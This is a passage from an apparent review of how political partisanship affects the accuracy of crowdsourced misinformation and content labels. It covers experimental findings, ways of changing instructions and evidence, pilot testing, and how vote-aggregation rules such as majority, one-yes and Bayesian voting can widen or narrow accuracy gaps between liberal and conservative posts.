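| 55/21 crowd, liberal posts | +0.43 | −0.23 |
| 55/21 crowd, conservative posts | +0.23 | −0.43 |

The mostly liberal crowd favours liberal posts by 0.20 in both columns. But its average is further from the truth on liberal posts if its members are credulous, and on conservative posts if they are sceptical. Knowing that a crowd leans left therefore isn't enough to predict which side's posts it will label less accurately.

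The workers in the 180-statement study were credulous, whereas the participants in Sultan and colleagues' experiment called headlines false more often than true. As the formula predicts, the latter were slightly more accurate on congruent headlines. The difference in material may explain the contrast, since people who expect an experiment about fake news have reason to be suspicious of headlines.

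A labeller whose average error is near zero may still misjudge individual posts. Distrust of the other side makes people overrate its false statements less, but it also makes them underrate its true ones, so it improves accuracy only when the first effect is larger. There is also little evidence that this happens in crowd work, because Draws and colleagues saw the pattern only in the exploratory data.

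### Are liberals or conservatives better labellers?

A gap in accuracy between liberal and conservative posts appears only when labellers' accuracy depends on which side a post favours. A difference in skill between liberal and conservative labellers does not produce this gap by itself.

Roitero and colleagues measured discernment, meaning how much higher someone rates true statements than false ones, relative to other workers. Their roughly 600 workers could look for evidence with a search engine that left out the fact-checkers' verdicts. Liberals scored 0.245 on average and conservatives −0.208, a difference of about 0.45 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.88), or about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers found no significant difference when they grouped workers by party. Opposition to the border wall also predicted better discernment, but views on climate policy did not. These mixed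 results make it hard to tell which part of a worker's politics matters. It may be that none does, because liberals and conservatives may also differ in age or education.

Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, suspected that comparisons of how well Democrats and Republicans tell true news from false depend on which news items researchers pick. He took an experiment with 24 headlines, in which Clinton supporters had told true from false better than Trump supporters, and repeatedly dropped eight headlines at random while keeping the set balanced. The Clinton supporters' advantage was statistically significant in only 49% of the 16-headline sets.

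For his own study, he drew items at random from about 775,000 Google News articles and 710 fact-checked stories, ending up with 49 true items and 31 false ones. A politically balanced group rated each item's leaning. Then 1,393 Americans judged eight items each on a scale from 0 to 6. Extremely liberal people rated true items 1.13 points above false ones, compared with 0.60 points for extremely conservative people. But liberals were also more influenced by whether an item's leaning matched their own. His regression implies that a match changed ratings by about 0.56 points for the most liberal respondents and −0.28 for the most conservative, though the latter estimate is indistinguishable from zero.

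Lee and colleagues also found that liberals separated real from fake headlines better, but in their experiment conservatives showed the larger congruence effect.

| | Better discernment | Larger congruence effect |
|---|---|---|
| Roitero and colleagues, statements | Liberals; no difference by party | Not compared |
| Clemm von Hohenberg, sampled news | Liberals (1.13 against 0.60, at the extremes) | Liberals (0.56 against −0.28, at the extremes) |
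| Lee and colleagues, headlines | Liberals (2.27 against 1.68) | Conservatives (1.72 against 0.84) |

The two studies can disagree about who is more biased because the measure also picks up differences between the posts. Write B_L for the liberals' congruence effect and B_C for the conservatives'. Each is a group's average rating of its own side's posts minus its average rating of the other side's. Subtracting one from the other gives:

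B_C − B_L = 2 × (average rating of conservative posts − average rating of liberal posts)

The averages on the right give liberal and conservative raters equal weight. If everyone finds one side's posts more believable, raters on that side will seem more biased. In the headline experiment, participants rated pro-conservative headlines 3.86 and pro-liberal ones 3.42. Twice that difference is 0.88, which is exactly how much conservatives' preference for their own side's headlines (1.72) exceeded liberals' (0.84). The ratings cannot show whether conservatives were more partisan or the pro-conservative headlines more convincing.

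In the study by Clemm von Hohenberg, the false items were more conservative than the true ones. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both rate true items one point above false ones, whichever side the items favour. If 80% of the liberal items and 50% of the conservative items are true, both people will rate liberal items 0.3 points higher on average. The measured congruence effect will then be +0.3 for the liberal and −0.3 for the conservative, although neither is biased.

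His results partly fit this explanation. When he balanced the items by political leaning afterwards, both the liberals' advantage in discernment and their larger congruence effect tended to disappear. In the regression, the congruence effect is almost the same for liberals and conservatives among true items. It still differs among false items, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

A better comparison shows people nearly identical content with only the political side changed, so that neither side gets the more believable version. Clemm von Hohenberg cites a review of over 50 such experiments, which concluded that the two sides were about equally biased, though critics dispute this. The unbalanced comparison may still be more useful to a platform. If more of the false posts it receives are conservative, its labellers will face that mix, and the platform needs to know how often they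 make errors on it.

The comparison changes again when people choose which posts to judge, as volunteers do. Clemm von Hohenberg simulated readers who mostly saw news from their own side. The most liberal readers' discernment fell from 1.13 to 1.05, while that of the most conservative barely changed. Most false items in his set were conservative, so conservatives were already seeing many falsehoods that suited their politics, whereas the simulation increased the share of such falsehoods for liberals.

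### Wishful thinking or different knowledge

Psychologists have two main explanations for the congruence effect. The first is motivated reasoning, in which people want their own side's claims to be true and judge the evidence accordingly. The second is that liberals and conservatives have heard different things and trust different sources, so they would rate claims differently even if both were trying only to be accurate. Letting labellers search for evidence should help more if they lack knowledge than if they are defending their side, so the distinction matters to anyone running a crowd.

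The lower threshold for congruent headlines fits both explanations. Someone trying to maximise correct answers should call more headlines true if they expect more of them to be true. In signal detection theory, the best shift in the threshold is the difference in log-odds between the two expectations, divided by d'. Sultan and colleagues estimated d' at 1.44, so a shift of 0.21 corresponds to a difference of about 0.30 in log-odds. A participant who expected 54% of their own side's headlines and 46% of the other side's to be true would shift their threshold by about this much without any wishful thinking. Those expectations would have been wrong in the experiment, where half of each side's headlines were true, but participants had no way of knowing that.

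People who thought they had seen a headline before lowered their threshold by 1.50, about seven times the effect of congruence (0.21). Sultan and colleagues estimated the two effects together, so the figure for congruence already accounts for whether people recognised the headline. This adjustment matters because partisans presumably see more of their own side's news. Recognition is a crude measure of knowledge, however, because people can know a lot about a topic without having seen a particular headline.

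If motivated reasoning takes effort, people with little time should do less of it. Sultan and colleagues gave half of their participants six seconds per headline, and the congruence effect did not change (difference 0.00, interval −0.08 to 0.08). This counts against the effortful version of the theory, though not against a quick preference for one's own side. Among participants with unlimited time, those who did better on a test of reflective thinking showed a somewhat stronger congruence effect, as the theory predicts. But the interval for that estimate barely excluded zero, and an earlier study they cite found no such pattern. Reflective people may also follow politics more closely, in which case the second explanation would predict the same result.

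The experiment by Lee and colleagues is a more direct test, because its warnings gave people new information that was unwelcome when the fake headline favoured their side. Participants first read that their fact-checker leaned liberal or conservative, but the warnings were identical either way.

| Fake headlines | No warning | Fact-checker from own side | Fact-checker from other side |
|---|---|---|---|
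| Congruent | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Incongruent | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |
| Congruence effect | 1.86 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

A warning from a political opponent lowered people's ratings of fake headlines that favoured their own side by 1.43 points. Conservatives' ratings of pro-conservative fakes fell from 4.71 to 3.19, and liberals' ratings of pro-liberal ones fell from 3.77 to 2.37. People determined to believe their own side should have dismissed these warnings, so the drop suggests that much of the congruence effect came from what people knew or expected, and that they would revise their beliefs when told otherwise.

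The table exaggerates the fall somewhat, because ratings of incongruent fakes were already close to the bottom of the scale and couldn't drop as far as ratings of congruent ones. Some participants may also have repeated the warning's verdict without believing it. An effect of 0.59 to 1.00 points remained even after participants were told explicitly that the headline was false. This is hard to explain by a lack of information alone, unless people doubted the fact-checkers.

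In the experiment on biased wording that Hinterreiter describes, liberals found fewer of the biased words in liberal statements, at least on the F1 measure. Yet in the regression, they rated these statements as more biased overall than the comparison group did, the opposite of what we would expect if they were protecting their side. Hinterreiter suggests that familiar phrasing sounds natural to people even when they sense that a text is slanted. If so, liberals missed the words more because they didn't recognise them as biased than out of loyalty. The test used only six statements, all about abortion, and the sample had too few conservatives to show whether they behave the same way.

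## Changing the instructions and the evidence labellers see

Warnings changed people's minds about fake headlines even when the headlines favoured their political side, so labellers' mistakes depend partly on what they know. A platform can change the question it asks labellers and the information it shows them, though not their politics. These changes matter most where partisan loyalty isn't the cause of an accuracy gap.

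### Vague rules, unfamiliar subjects and missing information

Suppose labellers are right about 95% of clear-cut posts and 55% of borderline ones, whether the posts are liberal or conservative. If 30% of liberal posts and 10% of conservative posts are borderline, they label 83% of liberal posts and 91% of conservative ones correctly. A clearer rule that raised accuracy on borderline posts to 80% would cut the gap from eight percentage points to three.

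Vague rules are one of several causes that need no partisan motive, and each should leave its own pattern of errors.

| Cause | How it could fall harder on one side | Errors to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule | That side posts more borderline material | Mistakes cluster on borderline posts, where even labellers of the same party disagree |
| Unfamiliar subject or slang | Few labellers know the people, places or dialect in its posts | Labellers who know the subject get the posts right, whatever their party |
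| Too little information | It posts more bare links or short replies | Misses and wrong flags both rise on those posts, and ratings bunch in the middle of the scale |

Partisan bias, by contrast, makes Democratic and Republican labellers err in opposite directions on the same posts. A vague rule can also produce mostly one kind of error. If the public understands "political" more broadly than the experts who set the reference labels, most of the mistakes will be posts wrongly flagged as political, as they probably were for liberal-targeting tweets in the troll experiment.

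The wording of a rule can affect how much groups of labellers differ. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues had people from four demographic groups label the same documents under four sets of guidelines, and the differences between groups varied widely with the guidelines. In an experiment on hate speech, Beck found that layout also matters, as people chose different labels when the questions were split across two screens instead of shown on one.

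But a detailed rule doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), a study of AI question answering, annotators used a written manual to judge whether single facts from news articles were biased. The manual listed nine categories of bias, including sensationalism and opinion presented as fact. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46) on 430 facts with five yes/no judgements each. Twitter's written policy also didn't clearly narrow the gap in the troll experiment.

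Unfamiliarity is hard to separate from politics, since people who know one side's slang often share its views. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study of toxic language, recruited annotators in a way that could help separate the two. Each post received two ratings from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black workers. If white liberals and white conservatives both wrongly flag posts in African American English as toxic while Black workers don't, unfamiliarity is a better explanation than party. Beck also found that annotators' first language affected their labels.

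### Letting labellers look for evidence

If labellers have too little information, evidence should help. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) tested this on 368 news articles from the collections of Allen and colleagues and Godel and colleagues. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of three versions of a task. In every version, workers skimmed the article for about a minute and rated it from 1 ("not misleading at all") to 7 ("false or extremely misleading").

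| Version | What workers did before rating | Pay per article |
|---|---|---|
| No research | Nothing more | $0.50 |
| Individual search | Spent up to five minutes searching for evidence on both sides, then pasted the best link | $1 |
| Shared evidence | Reviewed up to four links that searchers had found, then chose the most convincing | $1 |

The shared links were the most popular among liberals, moderates, conservatives and all searchers, so workers could see evidence that their own side had not chosen. In each version, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each article.

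Resnick and colleagues separately averaged liberals' and conservatives' ratings of each article, then correlated the two averages. The correlation rose from 0.819 with no research to 0.876 with individual search and 0.904 with shared evidence. Both increases appeared in at least 99% of 500 resampled sets of articles. The table also shows how well a single worker's ratings correlated with a journalist's.

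| Articles | Liberals with conservatives: no research / search / shared | One worker with one journalist: no research / search / shared |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.819 / 0.876 / 0.904 | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Allen and colleagues' collection, political | 0.69 / 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.42 / 0.43 / 0.42 |
| Allen and colleagues' collection, non-political | 0.90 / 0.93 / 0.98 | Not reported |
| Godel and colleagues' collection | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.53 |
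| Godel and colleagues' collection, fringe sites only | 0.69 / 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.33 / 0.33 |

On the political articles, evidence brought liberals' and conservatives' labels closer to each other but no closer to the journalists' labels. In Godel and colleagues' collection, evidence brought workers' labels closer to the journalists', but liberals and conservatives agreed with each other about as much as before. A platform that measured only partisan agreement would conclude that evidence worked on the political articles and failed in Godel and colleagues' collection.

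Some of the benefit of searching may come from who stayed in the study. Only 28% of people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% for no research and 39% for shared evidence, so those who did may have been more diligent. This can't explain much of the result for shared evidence, which had the highest partisan agreement, because nearly as many people qualified there as with no research.

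The articles were also weeks or months old when workers rated them, so workers who searched could often have found fact-checks that wouldn't exist yet for a new post. Search could widen a gap if fact-checkers cover one side's claims more thoroughly, because labellers would get better evidence on that side's posts. Resnick and colleagues, whose study Facebook funded, add that people who spread disinformation could plant supporting pages for labellers to find.

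### How the crowds compared with journalists

Four journalists rated all the articles, using the search version of the task. Resnick and colleagues held out one journalist at a time and measured how well the others' ratings correlated with that person's. The correlation averaged 0.65 for a single journalist, 0.70 for the mean of two and 0.73 for the mean of three. The team then calculated how many workers a crowd needed for its average rating to do as well.

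| Workers needed to match | No research | Individual search | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Two journalists | More than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

Once the team averaged several workers' judgments, having workers search separately worked better than having them share links. People who read the same links may make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. Matching one journalist took four workers who searched or eight who only read the article, and at the study's rates of pay either group cost about $4.

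Scoring every panel against one held-out journalist makes the comparison fair. Allen and colleagues scored their crowds against the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker against only one other. An average contains less random error than one person's rating, so it is easier to predict. When Resnick and colleagues used figures from Allen and colleagues' appendix to compare crowds and fact-checkers on equal terms, the crowd did slightly worse than a single fact-checker. This weakens the earlier evidence that people who read only headlines and first lines can match professionals.

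The journalists are not a neutral standard either. With individual search, it took three liberals or six conservatives to match one journalist. Resnick and colleagues point out that the liberals may have been better informed or may have shared the journalists' biases, and we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

### Why closer agreement does not mean equal accuracy

A high correlation can hide an error that both panels make on one side's posts, just as it could hide a bias among fact-checkers. For example, liberals and conservatives could agree perfectly but both rate every conservative article one point too misleading.

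| Article | Journalist | Liberal panel | Conservative panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal, accurate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Liberal, misleading | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Conservative, accurate | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Conservative, misleading | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The two panels' ratings have a correlation of 1 with each other, and each panel's ratings have a correlation of 0.97 with the journalist's. But if the platform flags everything rated 3 or higher, it will wrongly flag the accurate conservative article and make no mistakes on the liberal ones.

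Finding such an error requires comparing the workers' signed errors on liberal and conservative articles, but Resnick and colleagues report no results by the articles' leaning. Godel and colleagues' collection would allow a rough comparison, because its categories include liberal and conservative outlets. But with about 66 articles per side and accuracy near 80%, only a gap of at least about 14 points would be distinguishable from chance.

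### Reminders and predictions

Asking labellers to be impartial costs much less than paying them to search. Before labelling news sentences for *MBIC* (2021), a dataset on media bias, annotators read an instruction to leave their personal preferences aside and had to answer a question about the instructions correctly. The question checks whether people understand the request, but they may still be unable to follow it.

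In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024), annotators had instructions to rate how positive or negative a text was, rather than how they felt about it. A model trained on their labels still showed signs of bias towards well-known politicians. The paper's most likely explanation is that the annotators' opinions of the politicians influenced their ratings, but it calls the link with their political beliefs "not definitive". The study also had no comparison group without the instructions, so we can't tell whether they reduced the bias.

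Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, proposed measuring bias by comparing workers' opinions on a topic with their labels. According to *Investigating and Mitigating Biases in Crowdsourced Data* (Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), a 2019 study by the same researchers found that workers with strong opinions produced biased labels, as did experienced workers. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues report that the 2019 study tried three remedies: a reminder about bias, nudges tailored to the worker, and a request to predict what other people would answer. *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (2021) describes the approach as promising and able to improve data quality.

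A reminder that reduces labellers' partisan bias may still not narrow the accuracy gap. If it halved a congruence effect of 1.86 points, a crowd that is 55% liberal and 21% conservative would favour liberal posts by 0.32 points instead of 0.63. In a balanced crowd, however, the two groups' biases already cancel out, so the reminder would make individuals fairer without changing the difference between the two sides' average ratings.

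There is some direct evidence for asking labellers to predict other people's answers. In *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) asked Democrats and Republicans to judge whether statements were arguments and then to say how others would judge them. The two parties' predictions differed less than their own judgements. But the study defined bias as the difference between the groups, so this result shows that the predictions agreed more, not that they were more accurate. If both parties expect most people to misread a post, their predictions will agree on the wrong label.

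Resnick and colleagues had workers in all three versions predict what others would want the platform to do about an article, and warned that very poor predictions could disqualify them. This may have made everyone more careful, including the workers who did no research.

### Discussion, and whether partners know each other's politics

Labellers can also learn from one another. In *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, Duan, Ho and Yin (2020) had 331 Mechanical Turk workers decide whether political news statements were fact or opinion. An earlier Pew survey had found that people tend to call a statement factual when it suits their own side. In the experiment, 101 people worked alone and the rest formed 68 pairs with similar politics and 47 pairs with different politics. Partners answered separately, saw each other's answers, chatted for up to two minutes and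 then gave a final answer.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who worked alone, with a like-minded partner or with a political opponent (p = 0.193). The pairs exchanged fewer than three messages per statement on average, and nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn from each other. The experiment also had only 47 mixed pairs, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. In a separate task with artificial faces, where Duan and colleagues had trained workers to notice different features, people in pairs did better than people working alone (p = 0.040). Partners with different training gained no more than partners with the same training.

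Juncosa and colleagues, who recruited 432 Democrats and Republicans in 2023, gave pairs more time. Each participant had seven minutes to write a note about a political post on X, then up to 13 minutes to chat with a partner and agree on a joint note. Half of the 40 posts favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. Some pairs saw nicknames such as "Democrat 1" and "Republican 2", while others saw only "Participant 1" and "Participant 2". Three PhD students from outside the United States, whom the paper calls experts, rated the notes' helpfulness out of 10, as did 1,610 other people, half of them Democrats and half Republicans.

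The experts rated individual notes 2.9 on average and joint notes 3.4. The gain came mostly from pairs who did not see each other's party. The table shows the joint note's rating minus the average rating of the partners' individual notes.

| Who rated the notes | Party hidden | Party shown | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.76 | +0.16 | 0.004 |
| Democrats | +0.45 | −0.05 | 0.006 |
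| Republicans | +0.54 | −0.04 | 0.001 |

Everyone wrote alone first, so part of the gain may come from having a second try. Both groups had a second try, so that can't explain the difference between the columns.

Juncosa and colleagues suggest that people who know their partner's party make assumptions about the partner's character or motives. Averaged across the different kinds of team, experts' ratings fell by 0.70 points for mixed pairs and 0.56 for same-party pairs when people knew their partner's party. We would expect a much larger gap if hostility between the parties were the main reason for the drop. Among same-party pairs, ratings fell by about a full point for Democrats and very little for Republicans. Each kind of team wrote fewer than 40 joint notes for each side's posts, so these comparisons are rough.

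Hiding labellers' politics from their partners also seems to have helped both sides' posts about equally, by 0.70 points for Democratic posts and 0.52 for Republican ones. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. A platform therefore has good reason to hide this information if it wants better notes, but little reason to expect this to narrow a gap between the two sides.

The evidence that mixed teams help more on Republican posts is weaker. On Republican posts, the experts' ratings rose by 0.78 for mixed pairs and 0.11 for pairs of Republicans (p = 0.046). On Democratic posts, they rose by 0.50 for mixed pairs and 0.36 for pairs of Democrats (p = 0.73). Juncosa and colleagues made four comparisons of this kind, so a single p-value just below 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

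The experiment measured helpfulness rather than accuracy. It also couldn't show whether discussion reduces wrong flags, because every post already had at least two notes on X calling it misleading.

### Piloting two versions of a task

A platform can test a change on its own posts before adopting it. The first step is to watch a few people from each party do the task while thinking aloud, which shows where they misunderstand the rule. Resnick and colleagues did this for several months. They learned to ask whether an article was misleading rather than whether it was true, because this helped people judge the article as a whole. They asked separately how harmful it would be if people were misinformed about the topic. Otherwise, some workers might have judged falsehoods about trivial subjects more leniently, which would favour whichever side posted more of them.

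Next, the platform needs a set of posts with a known leaning and carefully checked reference labels, including enough deserving and undeserving posts from each side. It should randomly assign labellers to the two versions, with the same mix of parties in each, and use the same posts in both. Any qualification test should come before the assignment, so that a harder version doesn't end up with more diligent labellers.

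The main result is how much the difference between the two sides' error rates changes. For wrong flags, with FPR for the false positive rate, it is:

change = (FPR liberal − FPR conservative) in the new version − (FPR liberal − FPR conservative) in the old version

The same calculation with false negative rates measures misses. The invented results below show why a pilot needs both calculations. The old instructions contain only a question, and the new ones add a narrow definition.

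| | Old version, liberal / conservative | New version, liberal / conservative |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% / 15% | 18% / 14% |
| False negative rate | 10% / 12% | 22% / 13% |
| Accuracy if half the posts deserve the label | 80% / 86.5% | 80% / 86.5% |
| Accuracy if 12% deserve it | 72% / 85% | 82% / 86% |

The definition removed most of the difference in wrong flags but created a difference in misses, so it seems to have no effect on the accuracy gap in a test set where half the posts deserve the label. On a platform where only 12% of posts deserve the label, the gap would shrink from 13 points to about 5. Whether the smaller gap is worth the extra misses depends on what the platform does with flagged posts.

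To estimate the uncertainty, the platform can resample the posts, keeping each post's labels from both versions together. If the wrong-flag rate is about 20%, detecting a ten-point change takes roughly 500 independent judgements of posts that don't deserve a flag, per side in each version. A small pilot can therefore detect a large improvement, but not a change of two or three points.

Changing one thing at a time helps to identify the cause. If adding a definition mainly corrects labels on borderline posts, the old rule was too vague. If adding a glossary corrects labels on posts full of slang, the labellers lacked background knowledge. A platform that tries several versions should retest the best one on new posts, because its smaller gap in the pilot may be partly due to luck.

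## Combining several labels without widening the gap

After settling the instructions, a platform must choose a rule for combining several people's answers into one label. That rule can shrink, widen or reverse an accuracy gap, even if every labeller's answers stay the same.

### Majority vote and posts that mislead most people

If each labeller is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability:

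p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

In the troll-tweet experiment, workers given the bare question were right 69% of the time on liberal-targeting tweets and 83% of the time on conservative-targeting ones. The formula gives accuracies of 77% and 92% for their combined labels. The table extends the calculation to larger crowds. In its last two columns, labellers still average 69% accuracy on liberal posts, but a fifth of those posts mislead most people. Labellers are right 25% of the time on the misleading posts and 80% of the time on the rest (0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 80 = 69).

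| Labellers per post | Conservative posts | Liberal posts, all equally hard | Gap in points | Liberal posts, a fifth misleading | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 69% | 14 | 69% | 14 |
| 3 | 92% | 77% | 15 | 75% | 18 |
| 5 | 96% | 82% | 14 | 77% | 19 |
| 11 | 99% | 91% | 8 | 80% | 20 |
| Very many | 100% | 100% | 0 | 80% | 20 |

If all the posts on a side are equally hard, taking the majority label from a large enough crowd closes the gap, although using only three labellers widens it slightly. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows.

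The weak point in combining labels is the assumption that labellers make mistakes independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never communicate still make the same mistakes when they share evidence, concepts or hypotheses. Labellers share at least the post. If a username such as policestateme makes a bare link look political to one labeller, it will probably do the same to the next.

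On posts like these, adding labellers makes the crowd more likely to choose the wrong answer. A very large crowd is right only about the posts that a typical labeller is more likely to get right than wrong, plus half of those on which labellers are no better than a coin toss. In the example, that is 80% of liberal posts. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the jury theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The same is true in the table, where extra labellers improve accuracy on both sides' posts, but more on conservative ones.

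A platform can't tell from an average accuracy of 69% which kind of gap it has. To find out, it needs to sample posts from each side, collect perhaps ten or more labels per post, and count the posts that most labellers get wrong. If one side has many more of these posts, hiring more labellers will not close the gap.

### Requiring one yes, or three

Majority vote treats misses and wrong flags alike. The one-yes rule accepts more wrong flags in exchange for fewer misses, and a rule that requires every labeller to say yes does the opposite. If f is one labeller's false positive rate and m the false negative rate, three independent labellers produce these rates:

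| Rule | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 1 − (1 − f)³ | m³ |
| Majority | f³ + 3f²(1 − f) | m³ + 3m²(1 − m) |
| Unanimous yes | f³ | 1 − (1 − m)³ |

With the bare question, workers in the troll experiment probably missed about 31% of the political tweets among those targeting liberals and wrongly flagged about 31% of the rest. For conservative-targeting tweets, both rates are assumed to be 17%, which matches the observed accuracy. The next table applies the formulas to base rates of 12% for liberal-targeting tweets and 51% for conservative-targeting tweets.

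| Rule | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 31% / 17% | 31% / 17% | 69% / 83% | −14 points |
| One yes of three | 67% / 43% | 3% / 0.5% | 41% / 79% | −38 points |
| Majority of three | 23% / 8% | 23% / 8% | 77% / 92% | −15 points |
| Three yeses of three | 3% / 0.5% | 67% / 43% | 89% / 78% | +11 points |

The one-yes rule does badly on liberal-targeting tweets because 88% of them don't deserve the label, and each of the three workers gets a chance to flag them wrongly. Real workers tend to err on the same tweets, so wrong flags would increase less than this. But whether or not workers err independently, the rule can never produce fewer wrong flags than the average worker. It makes sense when a miss is much worse than a wrong flag, for example when a flag only sends a post to an expert for review.

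### The troll-post teams

Thebault-Spieker and colleagues report the opposite result. In their data, the one-yes rule improved accuracy for every kind of tweet and, when workers could see Twitter's policy, almost eliminated the gap. They assigned three random workers to each tweet and kept teams that had shrunk to two after exclusions.

| | Liberal-targeting | News-sharing | Conservative-targeting |
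|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, individuals | 69% | 78% | 83% |
| Bare question, one-yes teams | 81% | 90% | 92% |
| Policy, individuals | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| Policy, one-yes teams | 92% | 92% | 94% |

Politically mixed teams also did better than uniform ones, with more than twice the odds of a correct label in a regression on the team results (coefficient 0.81, standard error 0.23). Teams of Democrats and Republicans reached a precision of about 0.95 with either the bare question or the policy. All-Democrat teams reached 0.85 with the bare question and 0.89 with the policy, while all-Republican teams fell from 1.00 to 0.75. The researchers concluded that giving weight to minority views when combining labels may help make labelling fairer.

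A one-yes rule, under which a team labels a tweet "political" if any member does, can't have produced these figures on the same tweets. Under that rule, a team's recall must be at least as high as its average member's. But reported recall fell from 0.69 for individuals to 0.41 for teams with the bare question, and from 0.67 to 0.35 with the policy. The two sets of tweets were not identical, because some tweets lost too many workers to form a team, but only a very unusual selection would cut recall by almost half.

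The 92% accuracy on liberal-targeting tweets is also too high. If 12% of these tweets were political, individuals given the policy wrongly flagged at least 15 of every 100. A one-yes rule would keep those wrong flags, so its accuracy could not exceed 85%.

The reported recall and accuracy are also inconsistent with each other. About 41% of the tweets that workers saw with the bare question seem to have been political. Teams that found only 41% of the political tweets would have missed the other 59%, or about 24% of all the tweets, so their overall accuracy could be at most about 76%. But the lowest accuracy reported for any group is 81%, so the two sets of figures were probably scored in different ways.

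The precision and recall would make more sense if the researchers had scored how well workers found *non-political* tweets. Under a one-yes rule, a team labels a tweet non-political only if every member does. Teams would find fewer non-political tweets than single workers but be right more often about those they found, which matches the rise in precision and the fall in recall. If one worker recognises 69% of non-political tweets, two independent workers will both recognise 48% of them and three will all recognise 33%. The reported recall of 41% lies between these. This scoring would also explain why the researchers expected a precision of 0.6 from coin tosses, since 62% of the full set was non-political.

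This doesn't explain everything, though. The individual workers' precision and recall fit their accuracy better if "political" was the target. Majority vote should also have improved recall whichever label was the target, but the team reports the same 0.41 and 0.36 for majority vote.

The accuracy figures look more like what we would get if a team counted as correct whenever *any* member was right. Under the policy, at least one of two independent workers would be right on 93% of liberal-targeting tweets and 97% of conservative-targeting ones. The reported figures are 92% and 94%. We would expect them to be a little lower than the figures for independent workers because workers tend to err on the same tweets.

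If the team calculated accuracy this way, a platform can learn very little from the near-parity. When two people disagree about a yes/no question, one of them must be right, so this method counts every disagreement as a success. But a platform has to publish one label and doesn't know which of the two is right. The method also shrinks any gap, because it pushes all the scores towards 100%. Individual accuracies of 73% and 84% are 11 points apart, but with two workers per post, the chances that at least one is right are only about 5 points apart.

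The benefit of mixed teams might have the same cause, since people with different politics may disagree more often. Team size could also contribute, and the regression did not include it. In a crowd split evenly between two parties, half of two-person teams are mixed, compared with three-quarters of three-person teams, and a third member adds another chance that somebody is right.

Even at face value, the regression is weak evidence of parity. After Thebault-Spieker and colleagues combined the answers, the coefficients for conservative-targeting and liberal-targeting tweets still differed by 0.71, compared with 0.89 for individuals given the bare question and 0.74 for those given the policy. The difference was no longer significant, mainly because there were fewer teams than individual answers, which nearly doubled the standard errors. Anyone with the raw answers could settle the matter by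 reapplying the rule and counting misses and wrong flags for each type of tweet.

### Giving reliable labellers more weight

Majority vote ignores the fact that some labellers are better than others. Bayesian voting uses each labeller's known error rates to calculate the probability that a post deserves the label. It starts from the base rate b and adds a weight for each answer:

starting value = ln(b / (1 − b))

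weight of a yes = ln((1 − m) / f)

weight of a no = ln(m / (1 − f))

The post gets the label if the total is above zero. Suppose half of all posts deserve the label, one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the two weaker labellers say yes and the strong one says no, the total is 0.41 + 0.41 − 2.20, or about −1.39, so the post stays unlabelled even though a majority said yes.

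If the labellers' errors are independent and their error rates are known, this rule makes as few mistakes on average as any other. Singer and colleagues let the rates differ between the two groups of posts, which can narrow an accuracy gap considerably. In the troll example, a liberal-targeting tweet starts at −1.99 because so few such tweets are political, and each yes adds only 0.80 while each no subtracts the same amount. Two yeses and a no leave the total at −1.19, while three yeses bring it to 0.41. A conservative-targeting tweet starts at 0.04 and each answer moves it by 1.59, so two yeses out of three are enough to keep the total above zero.

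Bayesian voting therefore requires unanimity to label a liberal-targeting tweet political, but only a simple majority for a conservative-targeting one. It is 89% accurate on liberal-targeting tweets and 92% accurate on conservative-targeting ones, a gap of only 3 points. But it misses 67% of the political tweets from liberal-targeting accounts (about 8 of every 12) and 8% of those from conservative-targeting accounts (4 of every 51). A site that used these labels to ban politics would leave the missed tweets up. Conservatives could reasonably object that the site demands more evidence before removing a liberal post, even though its labels are almost equally accurate for both sides.

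Platforms rarely know their labellers' error rates. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates them without reference labels. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, estimates each labeller's accuracy from how often they match the guess, recalculates the labels with those accuracies as weights, and repeats until little changes. This works well if the unreliable labellers err in different ways. But if most labellers wrongly flag the same liberal posts, the method will treat the few who labelled them correctly as unreliable. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* proposes a model with correlated errors because existing models did not represent those correlations well enough.

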